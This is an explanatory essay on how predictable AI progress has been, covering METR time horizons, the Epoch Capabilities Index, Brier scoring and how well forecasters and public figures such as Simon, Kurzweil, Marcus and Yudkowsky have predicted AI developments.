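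The scoring rule doesn't seem to account for every sudden jump in capability. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models stay at chance until their loss falls below a certain threshold, even when the score gives partial credit. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that a jump in a score isn't enough to call an ability emergent. They want evidence that the network has reorganised internally, as complexity scientists would require of any other system.

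The clearest break of recent years came with reasoning models, which began to appear in September 2024, and had little to do with model size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared models on four broad measures, each built from many tasks. On three of them, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A scoring rule is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to affect many different tests at about the same time. Several things changed at once, including much heavier training on problems whose answers a computer can check. A power law fitted to the older kind of training could not have predicted these changes or their effects.

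### How METR fits a time horizon

Instead of asking which tasks a model can do, METR asks how long a task can be before the model fails half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. A model then gets six runs at each task. METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, which can be written

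P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^β)

where T is the 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The horizon measures difficulty, so it doesn't mean that the model works alone for that long. The models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Putting both into the formula gives a β of about 0.58, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The same curve puts the 90 per cent horizon at about 7 minutes and the 99 per cent horizon at about 7 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

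The curve is also flatter than it would be if the model made errors at a constant rate, which would give an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, not 27. Evidently, some tasks suit a model and others don't, whatever their length. METR found this with GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

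In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The March 2025 trend can now be checked against later measurements. The best public model then had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend for 20 months gives a little over 7 hours, about a quarter of the measured figure. But METR had also noticed faster progress since 2024, with a doubling time nearer four months. Extending that gives 32 hours, which is close to the measured figure. Growth stayed close to exponential but didn't keep to the seven-month doubling time, so the forecast depended on which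 years the forecaster chose to fit.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Epoch fits a statistical model to the scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, so it can compare AI models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores about 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores about 150.

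Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record. A line rising 14 points a year from the scores of the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, would have reached 167 to 169 by then, so Fable 5.2 was four to six months ahead of that trend, a modest error for a two-year projection. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is one data point.

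The two trends are roughly consistent. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 4.3 months. This agreement is mildly reassuring at best, because both measures favour tasks that a computer can mark, and a model trained on such tasks will do well on both.

### Other tasks, other lines

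Epoch's fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

METR included some tasks that call for judgement in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks doesn't measure how well models do work like this, and the trend for judgement tasks could in principle have a quite different slope.

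The slope of a trend can even depend on how reliable the work has to be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on its own research tasks. Between March and October, they rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, fitted to each month's two figures, puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. It doubles roughly every five months, which is close to METR's rate, though from a much lower level. But the 80 per cent horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

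Two points are too few to establish a curve reliably, and 80 per cent lies outside the range they cover. Still, Naam also puts OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon at 16 minutes, after allowing for badly specified tasks, and complains that it has grown far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Similarly, Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 per cent in METR's tests, but its 80 per cent horizon was about the same as that of older models. METR says the 50 and 80 per cent trends are very similar over the longer run. But a few months of gains at 50 per cent may change very little for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

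### Error bars, and tests without enough hard tasks

METR can only estimate a model's time horizon well if its tasks include some that the model usually fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that most tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. Lee (2026) explained in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that when Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in February 2026, its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. By May, METR had added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

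Fixing this requires longer tasks, which are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours uses 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the result may be out of date within months.

METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR treated each one as exact, although some rest on very few attempts and some on an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty throughout the calculation. An error as large as the usual difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 27-hour horizon might really be 12 or 62 hours. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

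The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This makes sense, because an error that stretches all the horizons by the same factor leaves the ratios between them unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the newest models would be further ahead than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more of METR's data.

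### When the slope changes

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is equivalent to about 110 days. Forecasts that extended the trend at any of these points would have been too low a year later.

The date when a trend's slope changed is hard to determine, even afterwards. Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's series to October of that year. Another of its analyses ties the change to the reasoning models of September 2024. A forecast that misses such a change can be far off. Epoch AI estimated that its index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. By November 2026, those two rates would lead to scores about 18 points apart, nearly the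 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

For the 2026 report cited above, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and scored them on how well they predicted the later part. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall on the three measures where progress had sped up. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well, including, on some measures, kinds whose long-run forecasts differ greatly. One of the eight, the hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch concluded that it could not determine the growth rate precisely.

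The trend in METR's review of Anthropic can also be explained in two ways. By Anthropic's internal index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae. Dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong and found that the points also fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The two accounts describe the past similarly but give different forecasts, because a jump doesn't recur unless another model family brings one.

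Trends can also slow. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve is consistent with almost any ceiling. But progress can level off abruptly, as CASP scores for predicting the structure of single proteins did within a few years of AlphaFold 2's leap in 2020. METR told Anthropic's readers that it had seen no evidence of a serious obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but that its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review and it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

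### What has been predictable

Trends are most reliable for predicting the loss of a model trained by a known method, which OpenAI extrapolated across a factor of 10,000 in computation. They are next most reliable for broad averages of performance on checkable tasks. Over the past two years, a straight line on Epoch's index was off by at most about half a year of progress, and a doubling time fitted to METR's recent data would have predicted well for about a year. Both would have failed if extrapolated from before reasoning models arrived, because nobody could have predicted their arrival from the earlier data.

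Forecasts differ widely even a year ahead. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours will become about 270 by November 2027, or nearly seven working weeks. If they double every seven months, as they did before, 27 hours will become about 90, or a little over two working weeks. Both figures would apply only to tasks like METR's, at a 50 per cent success rate.

Trends have been worst at predicting when a machine will do a particular thing, which is what people most often ask. No score on Epoch's index corresponds to proving the Riemann hypothesis, and no time horizon corresponds to designing an evaluation that METR's staff would want to use. To predict when a machine will do a particular task, a forecaster also has to judge how hard that task is for a machine, which the trend doesn't show.

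## Forecasts and public disputes, scored against what happened

Most public predictions can't be checked against events to see how well the forecaster judged a task's difficulty, because nobody said exactly what would count as doing the task or by when.

### How to score a forecast

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a probability, and an outcome that someone can check. "There is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system will reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025" meets these requirements, while "AI will transform mathematics" meets none of them.

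The most common score is the one the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 10 per cent forecast of something that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and the same forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.01. Lower scores are better. A 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than someone who says 50 per cent every time.

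Forecasters get the best score, which is the lowest, by stating what they really think. If an event has a true chance *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, and the second comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove. For an event with a 30 per cent chance, saying 30 per cent scores 0.21 on average, and saying 0 per cent scores 0.30.

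Forecasters have to be judged on many questions rather than a single score, because events that deserve a 10 per cent forecast still happen one time in ten.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier geopolitical forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes.

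One question was when an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six very hard problems. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, although *hurtling through 2026* notes that every model failed the sixth problem. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent. Their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

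The same thing happened with three written tests for language models. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the others covered general knowledge and the reading of long texts. Across these and the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts gave them 24.6 per cent. All four surprises were in the same direction, but they all depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to one bad guess than to four.

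The forecasters weren't generally too cautious about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

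The organisers also hoped that discussion would bring the two camps together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of argument, with incentives to argue well, barely changed either side's views. The first results haven't shown either camp to be more accurate, because people's accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-run risks.

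### Surveys and panels since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts for several AI benchmarks, including MATH, on which the best score was then about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by 2025, and Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. Google's Minerva scored 50 per cent in June 2022, close to the forecast for 2025. Progress on making image classifiers robust to deliberate tampering, however, was slower than the forecasters had expected.

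People who follow AI closely later did better. Around the end of 2024 the website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting very fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
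| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and doubted that faulty questions were the cause. OpenAI's later audit makes faulty questions a more plausible explanation, because the forecast was above the roughly 84 per cent that a model could reach by solving only the sound problems.

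The revenue forecast was the least accurate. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure, as the more optimistic forecasters might have done, gives only $19 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

On yes-or-no questions, the median forecaster did no better than chance. Three of these questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models, and it raised all three. The median probabilities were 60 per cent for cyberattacks, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 per cent each time.

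The newest results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round held between 20 April and 11 May. One question asked how long METR's 80 per cent time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

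Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That was METR's long-run rate before the 2024 speed-up, and the panel was still using something like it two years later. Benjamin Todd, a panel member and co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found the same mistake in his own earlier forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He expected models to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but they had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

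Forecasts of general human-level AI are much harder to score, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. They gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the date from a survey one year before. When asked about full automation of every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116. Machines that beat people at every task could also do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first. The 69-year gap is a good reason not to treat either figure as a considered prediction.

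### The small print of a Millennium problem

Hardly anyone expected the mathematical results of 2026. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that an AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. A week before Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected one in 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

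In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its expert panel for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explained his forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He found that "solved" meant judged solved by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before deciding. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so he put the chance at 2 per cent.

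AI systems then settled Navier–Stokes in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Mayland will still almost certainly be right, because neither proof can meet the two-year rule before late 2028. If the question resolves as "no", he scores 0.0004 and the experts score 0.01. Someone who foresaw both proofs but overlooked the two-year rule and said 100 per cent would score 1, the worst possible result. Todd, who gave a 7 per cent chance by December 2027, calls his estimate woefully off, but it would score 0.005 under the panel's rules.

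Scores are only as informative as the questions. Mayland's 2 per cent shows that he reads carefully, but his forecast for 2030 is better evidence of his view of AI. It was 40 per cent, twice the panel's median. The biggest influence on him was a remark early in 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis, who had a commercial interest, was being serious. Hassabis had the date nearly right, though a rival company solved the problem first.

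### Right about the direction, wrong about the date

Herbert Simon gave a talk in 1957 that he published with Allen Newell the next year. Simon and Newell, both founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, one would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

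Simon and Newell's chess prediction is the easiest to score. They expected it to come true within ten years, but it took almost 40, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Their other predictions are harder to score because they didn't say which theorems would count as important or which critics would judge the music. They also gave no probabilities, and their wording doesn't show how confident they were.

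In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked Simon and Newell's chess prediction, pointing out that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later he played Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and lost. AI researchers were delighted and treated the loss as a refutation. Dreyfus replied that he had described the programs of 1965 and never said that a computer couldn't play chess, which was fair. He was also right about the pace, since the prediction for 1967 failed. But his remark about amateur chess was out of date within two years, and readers who took it to mean there was a permanent limit were as wrong as Simon.

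Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" made the opposite mistake about time. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a machine with human-level abilities, using comparisons such as the brain's computing capacity, and how quickly AI developers would be able to afford that much. Together, the estimates gave a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says her premises were impressively correct, since progress did come mainly from more computation, but her date was about twenty years too late. The claim about her date is itself a forecast, because human-level AI by her definition hasn't arrived. Cotra did move her own date up to 2040 within two years, and she came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

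*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, has so far been too early, as Simon's forecast was, though by much less. In the scenario, AI automates programming and then improves itself far beyond human ability during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its figures for 2025 with events and found that progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion, but its valuation and its models' scores on SWE-bench Verified were lower than predicted.

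Lifland and Kokotajlo published the spreadsheet behind the grading, including a graph in the original that contained an error. The result depends on the averaging method. They got 58 to 66 per cent of the forecast pace by averaging within categories first, but averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, the leap to superhuman AI would fall between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. Events in 2025 cannot test the forecast of that leap, which is the part people argue about.

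### Kurzweil's dated predictions

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made more predictions about computers with specific dates than almost anyone. In 1990 he extended the trend in the strength of chess programs and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000, a much more accurate forecast than Simon's. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years.

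In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He counted 127 (86 per cent) as correct or essentially correct and three as wrong. In 2012 Alex Knapp of Forbes reviewed a dozen of the main predictions and judged most of them inaccurate. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the list independently, and they judged about half of the predictions to have come true. When Armstrong had a larger group of volunteers grade the predictions for 2019, they judged more than half plainly false.

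The gap between 86 per cent and around half comes mostly from vague wording and partial credit. Kurzweil predicted, for instance, that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Dictation software existed by then, so a lenient judge might give him partial credit, but nearly everybody still typed.

Even an agreed percentage of correct predictions would be hard to interpret. Without probabilities, a list of safe predictions scores higher than a list of daring ones, and nobody made a rival list for 2009 to compare with Kurzweil's. Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google, informally compared his own predictions with Kurzweil's in a comment on Aaronson's *On being wrong about AI* (2023). He thought many of Kurzweil's rested on little more than a belief in exponential curves, but conceded that they had turned out better than his own. Over time he had moved towards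 Kurzweil's view.

Kurzweil's best-known prediction is still unsettled. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake for charity. GPT-4.5 has fooled judges in five-minute games, but those don't settle the bet because its rules require judges to interview each candidate for two hours.

### Marcus's predictions and bets

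Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, has been right about several dated predictions and wrong about some of the larger questions. In 2024 he predicted that the year would produce seven to ten models of about GPT-4's ability and no massive advance. GPT-5 didn't appear until August 2025, so the prediction held up well, unless the first reasoning models, released in September 2024, count as a massive advance. For 2025 he predicted that no single system would manage more than four of ten hard tasks. Jessica Taylor marked this correct in *2025 in AI predictions* and thought that AI could perhaps do one.

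The ten tasks come from a bet that Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced on 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage had recently left OpenAI, where he had worked on policy. He bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They include:

- following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh
- mastering almost any new video game within hours
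- writing legal briefs without inventing cases
- producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize, or a screenplay worthy of an Oscar
- making a Nobel-level scientific discovery
- translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The loser will donate to a charity the winner chooses, with Brundage staking $20,000 and Marcus $2,000. Someone betting purely for money would need to be at least 91 per cent sure of winning to take Brundage's side (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Early in 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance.

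A panel of judges with a lot of discretion will decide the bet. Work in 2026 makes the proof task look nearly done, though the agreed test is to translate 20 papers from different fields without a failure. The Riemann proof might count as a Nobel-level discovery if the judges accept mathematics and think Alpöge's part in it was small enough. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it has to succeed at at least one of the three prize-level tasks (a book, a screenplay and a discovery), and judging the first two is partly a matter of taste. The bet is useful because both men wrote down the tasks before knowing the outcome, which is the main protection against the AI effect.

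Marcus did less well when he dismissed other people's forecasts. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd cites Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw what happened.

The larger dispute over Marcus's views can't be scored, because neither side said in 2022 which developments would count in its favor. In March of that year Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay arguing that making neural networks bigger would not be enough and that AI would also need older methods based on explicit symbols. Language models have improved enormously since then, which makes its title look wrong. But part of the improvement came from training on reasoning and from letting models write and run programs. In 2025 Marcus argued that this vindicated him, because a program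 manipulates symbols. His opponents reply that a neural network writes the program, and they count reasoning models as another kind of scaling.

### Admitting a mistake

In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, Scott Aaronson said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI but that it might take thousands of years. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent". Fourteen years later people ridiculed him for it, and he agreed that he had been wrong not to take seriously the chance of dramatic change within a decade.

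Aaronson says in partial defence that almost nobody had predicted what happened, and most experts hadn't either. Even Yudkowsky had expected someone to reach intelligence by discovering a key to it, not by making networks larger. Aaronson adds that he changed his mind when the evidence arrived, and spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI.

His diagnosis of the mistake is more useful than the defence. He had demanded evidence from people who predicted a dramatic change but not from people who predicted that things would stay the same. Suppose we take his own phrase literally, so that in 2009 human-level AI was equally likely to take 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000. Then there was a one in four chance of it by 2019 and an even chance within a century. Someone that uncertain should have been planning for the next decade, but "possibly thousands of years" conveyed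 only the far end of the range.

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at three to one, that by 2030 no AI would be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI released results on ten open problems. No AI had yet produced such a paper, but he thought one would very soon.

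Litt told Be Giant that he had expected a machine to need roughly the same skills as a human mathematician. The models still lacked many of those skills, but they were so far ahead of people in other ways, such as knowing the literature, that they did not need them. He had also assumed that a machine able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now considers false. So he was wrong about when and how machines would succeed, but his doubts about how much of mathematics they could do were partly justified.

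Yudkowsky has conceded much less about neural networks. In essays from 2008 he criticised people who expected such networks to become intelligent because they resemble the brain. He compared them to inventors who know only that birds fly, and argued that building a flying machine requires a concept of lift. He listed several schemes that people fool themselves with when they try to build AI without understanding intelligence, including running the best neural networks on powerful computers. The schemes he accepted as workable in principle were copying a brain in detail and repeating evolution.

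Critics on LessWrong, the forum Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, think this prediction was one of the most important for him to get right, and that he got it wrong. Engineers built today's systems by scaling up neural networks, without a theory of how intelligence works. One critic points out that the Montgolfier brothers flew a balloon in 1783 while believing that smoke rather than hot air lifted it.

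His defenders reply that he attacked a bad argument, not its conclusion. A network's resemblance to a brain is a poor reason to expect it to think, and he never said networks would fail. He also complained that nobody would know how such an AI worked, which has turned out to be a serious problem.

The defence is right that he made no explicit prediction, but the essays make clear that he thought the approach very unlikely to succeed, and anyone who had relied on them in 2008 would have looked elsewhere. Being right about the separate worry over opaque systems doesn't make up for that misjudgment. His confidence that protein folding was solvable held up much better. In that case he named a result without specifying the method. His view of neural networks was a judgment about a method, and he gave no date or probability that could prove him wrong.

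### Which predictions people remember

Taylor and Todd both reviewed recent forecasts and came to opposite conclusions. Taylor found that most notable predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected it to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which has a Brier score of 0.36, although it would have been a good forecast a year later. Brundage had thought AI capable of causing a very serious incident would probably arrive that year, which Taylor judged likely false. Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI over 18 months.

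Taylor collected predictions that somebody had thought worth announcing, and she warns that people who make notable near-term predictions about AI tend to expect a lot from it. Todd relied mostly on panels and surveys, whose organisers put the same question to everyone, including people who would never have announced a view. The panels are better evidence about informed opinion, and Taylor's collection shows how far to discount a confident statement from an AI company. Todd's rule is that developments the companies' leaders expect in six months tend to take six to eighteen. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

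The selection gets worse over time because people repeat the predictions that make a good story. Simon's ten-year forecast and Dreyfus's lost chess game are still remembered for that reason. Few people remember the researchers of the 1950s who made no predictions, or the many who correctly expected something dull. A striking success can mislead in the same way. If a thousand people each name a different year for some event, one of them will be exactly right, and a reader who hears only from that person will think it was skill.

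AI systems may make it easier to keep fuller records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on current events, for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were probably level with superforecasters on a changing set of questions. Superforecasters are a high standard, since Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

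Preseen, a company competing in the Metaculus Cup, is now trying to score news pundits' track records to decide which of them its system should rely on. Developers can also give a system only the information available on some past date and ask it to forecast what came next, which nobody can do with a person who has lived through the events. This works only if the system hasn't learned the outcome in training. The cup avoids that problem because, like CASP, it is a blind test.
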